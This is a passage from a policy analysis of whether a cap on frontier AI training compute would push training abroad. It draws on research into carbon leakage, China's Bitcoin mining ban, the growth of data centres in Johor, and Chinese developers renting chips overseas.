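The channels described so far all increase training or capability outside the regime, but another may reduce capability there. If non-members learn by copying leading models, slower progress inside the regime also slows theirs.

Carbon policy can also cause negative leakage. A country that taxes emissions gives its companies a reason to improve solar panels and batteries, which then become cheaper everywhere, so emissions fall in other countries too. A compute quota would cause negative leakage differently, by giving followers fewer new models and ideas to copy.

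The most discussed form of copying is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, keeps the useful answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Distillation is common and generally legal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. Developers also reimplement each other's ideas. Epoch AI cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first.

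tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, therefore ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate China's home-grown capabilities, which rest on domestic chips, talent and data, from those it derives from the United States. The second group includes smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, returning researchers and the help that American models give with research. A quota would reduce what followers gain from some of these, but smuggled chips would be as useful as before.

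Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, has a mathematical model of a leader and a follower. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. If the leader halts, the gap narrows and diffusion shrinks with it, until the follower has only its own research. Let s be the share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion when the leader halts. If the follower had been keeping pace and its own research continues at constant speed, Gan's result can be written as:

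months to draw level = lead in months × ln(1 ÷ (1 − s)) ÷ s

The middle column below applies this formula to a six-month lead. The last column adds the time the follower then needs to advance by as much as the leader used to in a year.

| Share of progress from diffusion | Months to draw level | Months to get a year's progress beyond |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 18 |
| 20% | 7 | 22 |
| 50% | 8 | 32 |
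| 80% | 12 | 72 |

A follower's dependence on the leader only moderately affects when it catches up, but greatly affects its progress afterwards, because it has nobody left to copy. If the dangerous level of capability is well beyond the present frontier, a halt could gain years against a dependent follower but only months against an independent one.

In Gan's full model, where research speeds up over time, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress, and the follower takes 12 months to catch up with a leader that has halted. Gan took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements, then calculated the diffusion share that would make them consistent, so neither the 81% nor the 12 months is a measurement. In the simpler constant-speed version, the same catch-up time would imply a diffusion share of 94% if the lead were four months and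 58% if it were eight.

A quota would normally slow the leader without halting it. In the constant-speed version, the follower never overtakes a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full pace at the same capability and date, so this condition is easy to meet. Gan also assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute. The running example's 40% cut in the leader's research compute would therefore slow the leader by only about 23%, and it would stay ahead with a smaller lead.

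All of this depends on followers staying short of chips. In Gan's calibration, a follower with as much compute as the leader closes the six-month gap in 4.4 months instead of 12. Growth in compute also shortens the time. If both sides pause, a follower that secretly resumes after one year catches up in 8.6 months, and one that resumes after two years catches up in 5.7 months.

Reverse leakage might not show up in a count of training compute. A developer that loses its teacher model may train more to make up for it. A quota could then raise compute use outside the regime and still lower the capability outsiders reach.

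### How far followers depend on leaders

Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. One would expect a fairly steady lag if Chinese developers mostly copied, or if their compute grew about as fast as their rivals' did. Epoch AI tentatively prefers the second explanation.

The copying is extensive. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An October report by the American think tank SCSP, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, puts the total at 44.8 million or more, including Anthropic's later accusation against Alibaba. It also says MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to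 a new Claude release within a day. These figures come largely from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses.

Reuters found less secretive examples of the practice in more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples, and used those to train an Alibaba model.

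The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much capability passes to the student, which experiments suggest varies greatly with the student's size and the task. On AIME, a mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8%. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on its outputs scored 72.6%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 28.9%, according to Epoch AI. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports that a small Meta model trained on worked solutions from three commercial models scored 52–55% on school-level problems, compared with 3% when trained only on questions and final answers. On harder problems, it improved from 11% to 12–16%.

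Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer reach similar broad capabilities with several times less compute, but doesn't make up for a tenfold shortage. Some Chinese companies face a shortage of roughly that size. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

People close to the industry disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan likewise described distillation as one of several ways Chinese laboratories cope with scarce compute. He added that they emphasize efficiency more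 than American laboratories do, largely out of necessity.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, makes a more detailed sceptical case. It argues that distilled answers mostly give a model a start, and that the big improvements come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts the problems many times and learns from its own successes, so it needs no teacher. DeepSeek trained one version of its reasoning model without that start, although less efficiently. Chinese experts could also write the training examples themselves, at greater cost.

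This is a good reason to doubt that blocking distillation would cripple Chinese laboratories. It is a weaker objection to reverse leakage as a whole, because followers also learn from published research and from seeing what works, and a quota would slow that learning too. *America First*, a 2026 newsletter post on the Chinese model Kimi K3, concludes that slowing American AI would plausibly slow open models elsewhere, but it relies on one researcher's rough estimate and acknowledges that his confidence in it is unknown.

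Blocking copying and slowing the leader are partly substitutes, because slowing the leader does little more to hold back followers who can no longer copy it. Parrack wants both. He thinks that a lead that rivals can distil or steal is "functionally illusory", and that a slower pace would give American laboratories time to improve their security.

Developments in late 2026 may provide a better test. China's lag may have widened to nine months, and Ahmed's explanations include a crackdown on distillation and tighter chip controls, whose effects will be hard to separate. For now, the evidence rules out a diffusion share near zero for the main Chinese developers, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish 20% from 80%. In the simple model above, that is the difference between 22 months and six years.

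## What research on carbon leakage has found

Some economists estimate carbon leakage by modelling the world economy, adding a carbon price in certain countries, and calculating how much emissions rise elsewhere. Others examine trade, company and power-plant data from the years after a real carbon price took effect. The models mostly predict moderate leakage, while the data show little in heavy industry and considerably more in electricity. For a compute quota, the leakage rates are less useful than the conditions under which an activity moved.

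### Forecasts from economic models

Most forecasts come from computable general equilibrium (CGE) models, which represent countries' industries, consumers and trade as equations fitted to real data. The modeller adds a carbon price, solves for the prices at which supply again equals demand in every market, and compares emissions with and without the policy.

*The Role of Border Carbon Adjustment in Unilateral Climate Policy* (Böhringer, Balistreri and Rutherford, 2012) compares results from several such models, which used a common dataset to simulate a coalition of developed countries acting alone to cut world emissions by 10%. Leakage rates ranged from 5% to 19%, with a mean of 12%. The coalition's output of energy-intensive traded goods, such as steel, fell by only 2.8% on average.

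Leakage in these models occurs mainly through business lost to foreign rivals and through cheaper fuel outside the coalition. The fuel channel is the larger one in many CGE studies, according to Böhringer, Fischer and Rutherford's draft *Border Carbon Adjustments Revisited*. But those studies assume that fuel producers compete. If OPEC instead limits its output to support the price, leakage through the oil market may drop drastically or even become negative.

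Branger and Quirion (2013), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, pooled 310 estimates from 25 modelling studies. Without border charges, leakage typically ranged from 5% to 25%, with a mean of 14%. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, found a mean of 27% across 25 studies, with estimates from −8% to 90%. Their sample has a larger share of models that cover only the energy sector or a few carbon-intensive industries, which may explain the higher mean.

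Both reviews find that leakage falls as more countries join, but they differ on how fast. Branger and Quirion calculate that the rate would drop by about 7 percentage points if the coalition grew from Europe alone, with 15% of world emissions, to most developed countries plus China, with 71%. Chen and colleagues estimate a drop of 4.7 points for each additional 10% of world emissions, which would imply about 27 points over the same range. Chen and colleagues also cite a model in which leakage through lost competitiveness falls from 28% to 3% when China joins the European Union in the coalition.

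Leakage can be much higher when a small country acts alone. *Carbon leakage in a small open economy* (2020) estimates that a Danish carbon tax would have a leakage rate of around 70%, and attributes the high rate to the EU climate policies that already apply in Denmark.

Researchers also disagree on some basic questions. Branger and Quirion found that CGE models give leakage rates about 6 percentage points higher than other models do, whereas Chen and colleagues found that they give rates 17 points lower. Modellers also disagree on whether deeper emissions cuts raise the leakage rate. In one model that Branger and Quirion cite, the rate falls from 32% to 27% as Europe's cut deepens from 10% to 30%, while in another it rises from 15% to 21%. Estimates also depend on how readily modellers assume buyers will switch between domestic and foreign versions of a product. In Branger and Quirion's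 analysis, changing that assumption from low to high adds about 3 points to the rate. Their analysis still leaves roughly half of the variation between estimates unexplained.

### What happened to industry

The EU Emissions Trading System is the most studied real case. It began in 2005 and covers some 14,000 power stations and industrial sites. Naegele and Zaklan (2017), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, calculated the carbon embodied in traded goods and tested whether the system's costs had changed those flows. They tried four measures of how strictly the system treated each sector and found no evidence of leakage. In an early version of the work, the cost of carbon ranged from 0.1% to 50% of the product's price across sectors, which is enough variation for a strong effect to show up.

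Trade data can miss production that a company moves between its own plants. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses the emissions that 1,122 multinationals reported by region from 2007 to 2014. The EU system regulated 261 of them. If these companies had moved production out of Europe, the European share of their emissions should have fallen faster than at the other companies. The share did not fall faster, and the researchers could rule out a leakage rate above 14%. Regulated companies even reduced their emissions outside Europe. The study could not detect sales that European companies lost to foreign rivals, which would also count as leakage.

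Companies' stated plans suggested more leakage than their behaviour did. In a survey of about 800 manufacturers that Dechezleprêtre and colleagues cite, regulated firms were more likely than others to say they might shrink their European operations in response to future carbon pricing. Yet French factories under the EU's emissions trading system cut their emissions by 8–12% in its second phase without reducing employment or value added.

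Investment is the main exception. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues cite an Italian study in which regulated firms opened slightly more foreign subsidiaries and more noticeably expanded production in their existing ones. In Germany, the extra foreign investment came from a small group of firms that had less capital tied up in plant and equipment, so they could probably move more easily.

Chen and colleagues reviewed emissions trading systems worldwide and found a similar pattern. The table gives their pooled results. An interval that excludes zero is evidence of an effect, but the numbers are not leakage rates, and their sizes cannot be compared between rows.

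| Outcome | Studies pooled | Pooled effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| International trade | 3 | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 |
| Emissions moved within a company | 4 | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
| Electricity generation outside the regulated area | 4 | 0.22 | −0.03 to 0.46 |
| Investment outside the regulated area | 4 | 1.07 | 0.54 to 1.59 |

The averages hide large differences between countries. In China's pilot systems, regulated firms shifted emissions to unregulated sister companies and invested elsewhere, although the carbon price averaged only about $5 a tonne. In Japan, by contrast, firms under the Tokyo and Saitama systems cut emissions at their unregulated sites too.

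Evidence from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, is less reassuring. The treaty set binding limits for many developed countries but not for developing ones, and the United States never ratified it. *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011) found that these commitments raised the carbon embodied in committed countries' imports from uncommitted countries by around 8%. This differs from a leakage rate, which expresses the increase as a share of the domestic cut in emissions. If a country's imports had embodied 100 million tonnes of carbon, the increase would be 8 million tonnes, which is 10% of a domestic cut of 80 million tonnes but 50% of a cut of 16 million.

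In later work, Felbermayr (2018) reported that Kyoto reduced emissions on members' territory but did not affect their carbon footprints, the emissions embodied in what they consume. This suggests that imports offset much of the reduction. The method is open to dispute because countries chose whether to accept a limit, and emissions in those that did may have been on a different path anyway. To address this, Felbermayr predicted Kyoto membership from whether a country, or its neighbours, had joined the International Criminal Court. This works only if membership of the court has no other connection to emissions.

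Recent work with broader data also finds some leakage. Teusch, D'Arcangelo and colleagues (2024), in *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk of carbon leakage*, studied cement and steel plants over a period when the gap in carbon prices between trading partners more than quadrupled. By a rough calculation, leakage through trade offset about 13% of the domestic cuts. Another OECD paper, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, covers 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020. The median leakage rate it finds is about 3%, but the average is 14% because a minority of cases, such as basic metals and small open economies, have much higher rates. Carbon taxes and emissions trading caused the increase in imported emissions, whereas support for clean technology tended to make imports less carbon-intensive.

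In most industrial sectors, leakage through trade has been too small to detect or a modest fraction of the emissions cuts, but it has been larger in the sectors and countries most exposed to trade. "No leakage" is therefore too strong a summary of the industrial evidence.

### Why electricity leaked more

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) has capped emissions from power plants in a group of north-eastern American states since 2009. Neighbouring Pennsylvania and Ohio had no cap during the years that economists have studied most. Fell and Maniloff (2018), in *Leakage in regional environmental policy*, used detailed data on generation and transmission to compare plants in the RGGI states, in Pennsylvania and Ohio, and in states too distant to be affected.

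*Cap-and-trade, clean energy, and negative leakage* (Stump, 2025) reports estimates that RGGI cut its members' emissions by 8.8 million tons and that emissions in Pennsylvania and Ohio rose by 4.5 million tons, a leakage rate of 51%. The replacement power came mainly from gas, which emits much less than coal, so the share of generation that moved was probably larger than the share of emissions.

Several features of electricity made this easy. A buyer cannot tell one plant's electricity from another's. The transmission lines were in place and the neighbours already had gas plants that could run for more hours, so nobody had to build anything. Grid operators also call on the cheapest available plants first, so a small extra cost can shift output within hours. A steelmaker that wants to leave, by contrast, has to write off a plant, build another, pay for freight and persuade customers to accept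 the new source.

The 51% estimate is far from settled. An earlier version of the same work, Maniloff and Fell's *Beneficial Leakage* (2015), put the leaked share at about a quarter. New York's grid operator found no leakage, according to Power Magazine's *NYISO*. Munasib and co-authors compared the RGGI region with an artificial region built from other states. They found some leakage and lower emissions from coal, but no fall in the power sector's total emissions.

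RGGI's effect is hard to isolate, in large part because the program started during a recession and just as shale gas was becoming cheap, and both would have reduced coal use without it. The cap was also loose until 2014, when the states cut it from 165 million allowances to 91 million. Stump's undergraduate thesis, which follows generation until 2023, again finds more gas power in the neighbouring states. Solar power rose there too, but these states had no commercial solar plants before 2007, so the increase is weak evidence about RGGI's effect.

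A recent simulation by the consultancy TCR, submitted to Maryland's legislature, produces a leakage rate above 100%. With allowances at $20 a ton, efficient gas plants in member states lose business to coal plants in neighbouring states, and total emissions rise by 2.9 million tons a year. The forecast was prepared for a political debate, so it deserves less weight than the studies of actual generation. It still shows that the leakage rate depends on which plants have spare capacity. In Fell and Maniloff's data these were mostly gas plants, while in the simulation many of them burn coal.

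### Why forecasts and observations differ

Carbon prices were low for most of the period the industrial studies cover. In the EU system's first phase, governments issued so many allowances that the price fell very low, and firms could not save allowances for later. After that, free allowances continued to protect the industries most exposed to foreign competition. A model that applies a substantial price to every tonne of emissions therefore simulates a policy that European manufacturers have rarely faced.

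But a low carbon price cannot be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues found almost no relationship between the carbon price and the leakage rate across the models, and they suggest that economic structure and energy efficiency matter more. China's pilots also caused investment leakage at a carbon price of $5 a tonne.

Transport costs and existing plants also keep production in place. Cement and steel are expensive to ship relative to their value, and most models leave out transport costs. A company that has already paid for a plant will keep running it as long as sales cover its operating costs, even if it would not build there again. Relocation therefore appears first in decisions about where to build the next plant, which is probably why investment has responded when trade has not. A study that covers seven or eight years will miss much of it. Many models also miss it because they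 assume that capital cannot move between countries.

Models also estimate leakage through every channel, including cheaper fuel. Comparisons of regulated and unregulated firms cannot detect the fuel channel, because a lower world price reaches both groups. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues' upper limit of 14% is therefore compatible with a model that predicts worldwide leakage of 12% or even 20%.

Few carbon prices have been high, so economists have studied energy prices instead, which have varied much more. *Revisiting Carbon Leakage*, an IMF paper by Misch and Wingender (2021), takes this approach. Earlier studies of this type, which Dechezleprêtre and colleagues summarise, found that higher energy prices raise net imports slightly, and only in energy-intensive industries. The method assumes that companies respond to a carbon price as they would to any other increase in energy costs. They may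 not, since a company might expect a fuel price to fall again but a carbon price to keep rising.

### How training compares with carbon

These percentages describe emissions, mostly under mild policies, and no developer has yet had to respond to a compute quota, so they are not forecasts for AI. But the conditions that made carbon leakage high or low can be compared with those of frontier training.

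Shipping costs are the clearest reason to expect more leakage. A trained model is a file, and customers can use it over the internet from almost anywhere. It is even more mobile than electricity, whose generation leaked from the RGGI states only to places with suitable transmission lines. Laws might still keep a foreign model out of a member's market.

How easily training could move would depend on how long the quota had been in force. In the first months, training would probably move less easily than electricity generation did, because non-members' chips are mostly in use, whereas Pennsylvania's gas plants had spare capacity. Later, it would probably move more easily than steelmaking. A data centre needs power and chips but no ore, port or nearby customers, and it is quicker to build than a steelworks. Developers also replace their chips every few years, while a steelworks can last for decades,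 so past investment would tie developers to a country for less time. This assumes that the host country can buy the chips.

The tightness of the limit also suggests more leakage, at least in absolute terms. European firms could pay for extra emissions, and many found cheap ways to reduce them. Under a quota without trading, developers could not pay to exceed the limit, and MIRI's proposed limit is far below the largest runs of 2025. A developer could work on efficiency instead, but it could not do the same training with less compute the way a factory can make the same product with less carbon. It is unclear whether a tighter quota would also raise the leakage rate, because the reduction inside the regime would grow too. Carbon models disagree on this point, and none of the observed cases involved a limit nearly as strict, so they don't resolve it.

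Governments' interest in the industry is another reason to expect more leakage. They have long protected steel and aluminium, and Resources for the Future notes that industrial policy is popular again. But a government that wants a steel industry doesn't need the emissions, since cleaner plants could make steel without them. A government that wants its own frontier models does need the training to happen somewhere, and it may have military reasons to pay for training that no company would find profitable. Carbon research offers little information about this kind of buyer.

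Frontier AI has few developers, which probably means less leakage but makes the amount harder to predict. A regulator can watch a dozen developers far more closely than 14,000 industrial sites, and can write rules for their foreign subsidiaries. But a study of 1,122 companies can find average leakage near zero even if a few of them moved, whereas one departure among the four developers in the running example can raise the leakage rate from zero to 45%.

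Chip supply is also concentrated, with TSMC making nearly all advanced chips. Chips correspond to oil in the carbon models. If a quota reduced demand and chipmakers cut production instead of prices, as OPEC may do with oil, hardware would not get much cheaper for non-members. Demand is currently strong enough that chipmakers might sell the same chips to other buyers, unless export rules prevented it.

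A compute quota regime could also have wider coverage than carbon policies have had, and both reviews of the models associate wider coverage with a lower leakage rate. The EU produced about 15% of world emissions when its carbon market began, whereas the United States and China together have more than 80% of AI compute. A quota regime that included both countries would start with a larger share of AI compute than any carbon market has had of emissions.

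Another difference is that the spread of technology abroad, which limits carbon leakage, could increase the leakage of AI capability. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues suggest that cleaner technology developed in response to the European carbon price may have helped companies cut emissions at their plants elsewhere. A compute quota would similarly reward developers for getting more out of each operation, and their methods would probably reach other countries within months. But these methods would give a developer outside the regime no reason to use less compute. It could use them to train a more capable model with the chips it already had.

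## What happened when computing was restricted in one place

No government has capped AI training, but several have restricted other computing or provoked companies into threatening to leave. China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, and American export controls have pushed Chinese developers to train their models abroad. The Chinese developers' response is the closest example of what a quota might cause, because they moved large training runs across borders.

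### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners are computers that compete to guess a number. About every ten minutes, the network pays new coins to the winner, and each miner's chance of winning equals its share of all the guesses. Their combined guessing speed is called the hashrate, which analysts measure in exahashes per second (1 EH/s is 10^18 guesses per second).

In May and June 2021 the Chinese authorities ordered Bitcoin mines to close. The world's total hashrate, estimated from Bitcoin's public records, fell from a peak of about 180 EH/s in mid-May to roughly half that in early July, and was back at its old level in December.

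Where the machines went is less certain. The standard estimates come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which infers each country's share of mining from the internet addresses of a sample of miners. Its *Bitcoin mining* (2022) put the American share at 37.84% after the ban, the largest of any country.

| Recorded share of world hashrate | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
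| China | 46% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |

The recorded hashrate of zero for China is almost certainly wrong. It jumped to 30.47 EH/s in September, according to Forkast, and nobody could have rebuilt that much mining capacity in a month. More likely, many miners never stopped. South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* reports that they used overseas proxies to hide their activity until they thought it was safe. Some of the machines recorded in other countries that summer were therefore probably still in China.

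China's hashrate fell from about 83 EH/s before its ban on Bitcoin mining to 38 the following winter, while the rest of the world's rose by the same 45. The world total was near 180 EH/s at both times. The true leakage rate was probably lower than the 100% these figures suggest, because Bitcoin's price reached a record in November 2021 and the world total would likely have grown past 180 without the ban.

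Some of the shift would have happened anyway. The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded* points out that China's share had been declining steadily for a year before the crackdown. It fell from about 75% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021. At that pace it would have reached about 32% by January 2022 without a ban, so the ban may explain less than half of the drop from 46% to 21%.

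Mining could move quickly because each machine works alone. Its owner can unplug it, ship it, and plug it in wherever there is cheap power and an ordinary internet connection. Higher earnings also attracted replacements. The Bitcoin network issues the same number of coins however many miners compete, so when half the machines shut down, each remaining machine soon earned about twice as much. The main obstacle was finding somewhere to plug the machines in. Kazakhstan took in many of them and was rationing miners' electricity by the winter.

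AI has no close equivalent of that payment rule, so a quota might send some customers to foreign developers but would not automatically double their income. The ban is better evidence about enforcement. A government with extensive surveillance powers banned mining outright, and about a fifth of the world's mining was still running on its territory half a year later. But miners can scatter their machines among many small sites, which is much harder to do with a frontier training run.

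### Singapore's pause and the growth of Johor

Singapore has little land and few sources of renewable power. It stopped approving new data centres in 2019, when existing ones used about 7% of its electricity. It began accepting applications again in 2022, and a year later awarded about 80 megawatts (MW) of capacity to four operators, compared with more than 1,000 MW already running.

Existing sites in Singapore stayed open, so no computing had to leave, and any leakage was investment leakage, in which new sites are built elsewhere. The obvious place to build was Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait, which is close enough to serve customers in Singapore without noticeable delay.

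Johor's data-centre capacity grew very fast. The research firm Structure Research put the contracted capacity there at under 400 MW at the end of 2023 and has since put it at over 2,300 MW, according to 华尔街见闻's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article from the Chinese magazine Caijing. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, gives all of Malaysia only 100 MW in 2023 and projects 3,500 MW by 2027. The two figures for 2023 conflict unless they cover different things. Contracted capacity presumably includes space that customers had reserved but nobody had built.

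The timing suggests that Singapore's pause did not cause all of this growth. Most of it came after the end of 2023, when Singapore was approving a few data centres again. Suppose that without the pause Singapore would have added 150 MW a year for three years (an invented figure). The displaced 450 MW would be more than everything contracted in Johor at the end of 2023, but only a fifth of the later total. The pause could therefore explain most of Johor's early growth but only a small part of the overall boom.

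Johor had many other attractions. CSIS notes that data-centre companies go where power is cheap, obstacles to building are few and governments offer financial incentives. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, also cites the region's land, growing digital markets and readiness to do business with both Washington and Beijing. AI also changed the demand. Nearly half of Malaysia's projected capacity for 2027 suits the most advanced Nvidia chips. Chinese companies are among the biggest tenants, and they wanted those chips for reasons unrelated to Singapore.

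Satariano and Wu (2026) report in *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* that the growth of data centres in Malaysia is straining local resources. A host government may eventually restrict building, as Singapore did.

The main lesson for a quota is how quickly a country with almost no data centres can become a major host. Malaysia went from a minor location for data centres to one of the world's largest in about the term of a five-year quota agreement. The case is weaker evidence on whether developers would move to escape a limit on computing, because Singapore restricted buildings, not how much computing companies could use elsewhere.

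### Chinese developers training abroad

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent the same chips in other countries. Renting had become a crucial workaround for training leading models, according to *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

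People in the data-centre business described the arrangement to Caijing as "train abroad, infer at home". A developer trains its model in a foreign data centre, because training needs the best chips. It then answers users' requests from data centres in China, which is less demanding. A training quota would encourage a similar division, because it would not restrict serving users from home.

News organisations and officials have named several companies and places:

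- The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their newest models in South-east Asia. DeepSeek was an exception and still trained in China, on chips it had stockpiled.
- A company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, according to a New York Times report that The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites.
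- In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, said that Moonshot had trained on a cluster of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand. 华尔街见闻 links this accusation to Kimi K3, a Moonshot model that came close to the best American models on several tests.
- ByteDance was expected to lease 628 MW of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027, according to CSIS.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that computing rented abroad makes up 23% of China's total in 2026 (cited in Garcia Herrero, *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, 2026). About two-thirds of that rented computing is in South-east Asia. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which summarises a South China Morning Post article, puts remote access at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026. If all of those chips were used only for training,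 at 40% of peak speed, they could complete about 25 runs the size of Grok 4 in a year.

These estimates are rough. If 1 million H100-equivalents are 23% of China's computing, China's total is about 4.3 million, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. No public record shows which data centres serve Chinese customers. Garcia Herrero attributes 32% of working capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia to Chinese owners or tenants, but the share would be 63% if every unidentified tenant were Chinese.

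Sales records don't help inspectors much in locating the chips. Singapore approves very few new data centres. Nvidia bills about 22% of its revenue to customers there, but more than 99% of the equipment goes elsewhere, according to 华尔街见闻.

The engineers mostly stayed in China and worked over the internet. Moving the training data was sometimes harder. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. Chinese law also limits the export of personal data, so some customised training stayed in China.

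The United States closed much of this route with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that, a week earlier, some Chinese companies were contacting data-centre operators to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad before the rules tightened. Developers who expected a quota would have the same reason to sign foreign leases early.

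The reported effects suggest that Chinese AI companies relied heavily on rented chips. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of the rule, "It sets everyone back in China." Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign computing. Z.AI's next large model may slip into 2027, though American companies' defences against distillation had already delayed it. Tencent is considering spending up to half of its budget for Nvidia chips and rentals on Chinese suppliers instead, but those suppliers can't meet the demand.

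Most of this evidence comes from unnamed people at or near the companies, who spoke no more than two weeks after the rule began and were partly describing what they expected to happen. The companies also have an interest in how Washington sees the rule, but it isn't clear whether they would gain more by exaggerating the damage or playing it down.

This case is better evidence than the others that large-scale training can move to another country. It shows that developers can run a competitive training programme where they have few staff, on chips they don't own. It does not give a leakage rate, because nobody knows how much training Chinese companies would have done at home with free access to chips.

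China had not forbidden its companies to train abroad, and it wanted them to succeed. Governments in a quota regime would be restricting their own developers, and could fine a parent company or prosecute its managers for a training run in Johor. The Chinese case is therefore a better guide to a quota that covers only training on members' soil than to one that also covers training by their companies abroad.

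### Threats to leave over AI rules

Companies have also said that AI laws would drive them out. In May 2023, while the European Union was still drafting its AI Act, Sam Altman said in London that OpenAI would try to comply but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. OpenAI later opened offices in Dublin and Paris, and in 2025 it signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models.

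In June 2023 more than 150 executives, including those of Siemens and Renault, warned in an open letter that the draft law could push innovative companies to move abroad. Mistral, a French developer that lobbied hard against the rules for general-purpose models, stayed in France and in 2025 announced a large data centre south of Paris.

Meta went furthest towards carrying out a threat. In July 2024 it said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its licence for those models then excluded companies and individuals based there. Meta's complaint was largely about data-protection law, and it continued to run its apps and offer its text models in Europe. It withheld a product from the EU market but moved no training, since it was not training its largest models there.

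A similar dispute arose in California over SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety measures for models that cost over $100 million and used more than 10^26 FLOP to train. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that it could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. The governor vetoed the bill, so the warning was never tested. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco.

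Threats to leave are weak evidence of what companies will do, like the survey answers of European manufacturers who expected carbon pricing to shrink their operations. But this record does not show that such threats are bluffs, because leaving would have achieved little in these cases. The AI Act applies to anyone who offers a model in the EU, wherever it was trained, and SB 1047 would have covered companies that did business in California from elsewhere. The gain from moving in the relocation condition was therefore close to zero.

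The laws were also much milder than a quota. They required documents, tests and reports, but none limited the size of model a company could train. A developer that accepts some paperwork to keep its European customers might still move a training run it considers essential to its future.

A developer's staff and its chips can be far apart. OpenAI's researchers work in San Francisco, but its best-known data centre is in Abilene, Texas, where land and power are easier to obtain. A large developer that moved a training run abroad would be extending an arrangement it already has, and its researchers would not need to move.

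### What it would take to move a frontier run

A Bitcoin miner that loses its internet connection for an hour loses only an hour's earnings. A frontier training run is a single job spread over tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results over very fast links. The host country therefore needs a large data centre, or several linked ones, with enough electricity available at each location.

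The table gives rough sizes for a three-month run on H100s at 40% of their peak speed, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its server and cooling. Newer chips need perhaps half as much power for the same work.

| Training run | FLOP | H100s needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| At MIRI's proposed limit | 10^24 | 320 | 0.5 MW |
| Ten times that limit | 10^25 | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| The size of Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 160,000 | 225 MW |
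| Five times Grok 4 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 800,000 | 1,100 MW |

By this estimate, the 628 MW that CSIS expected ByteDance to lease in Malaysia could support nearly three training runs the size of Grok 4's at once, if the sites held enough chips and ByteDance used them only for training. A run five times larger would exceed that capacity and require the developer to link the sites. South-east Asia could therefore already host training at the scale of mid-2025, but probably not the largest runs of late 2026.

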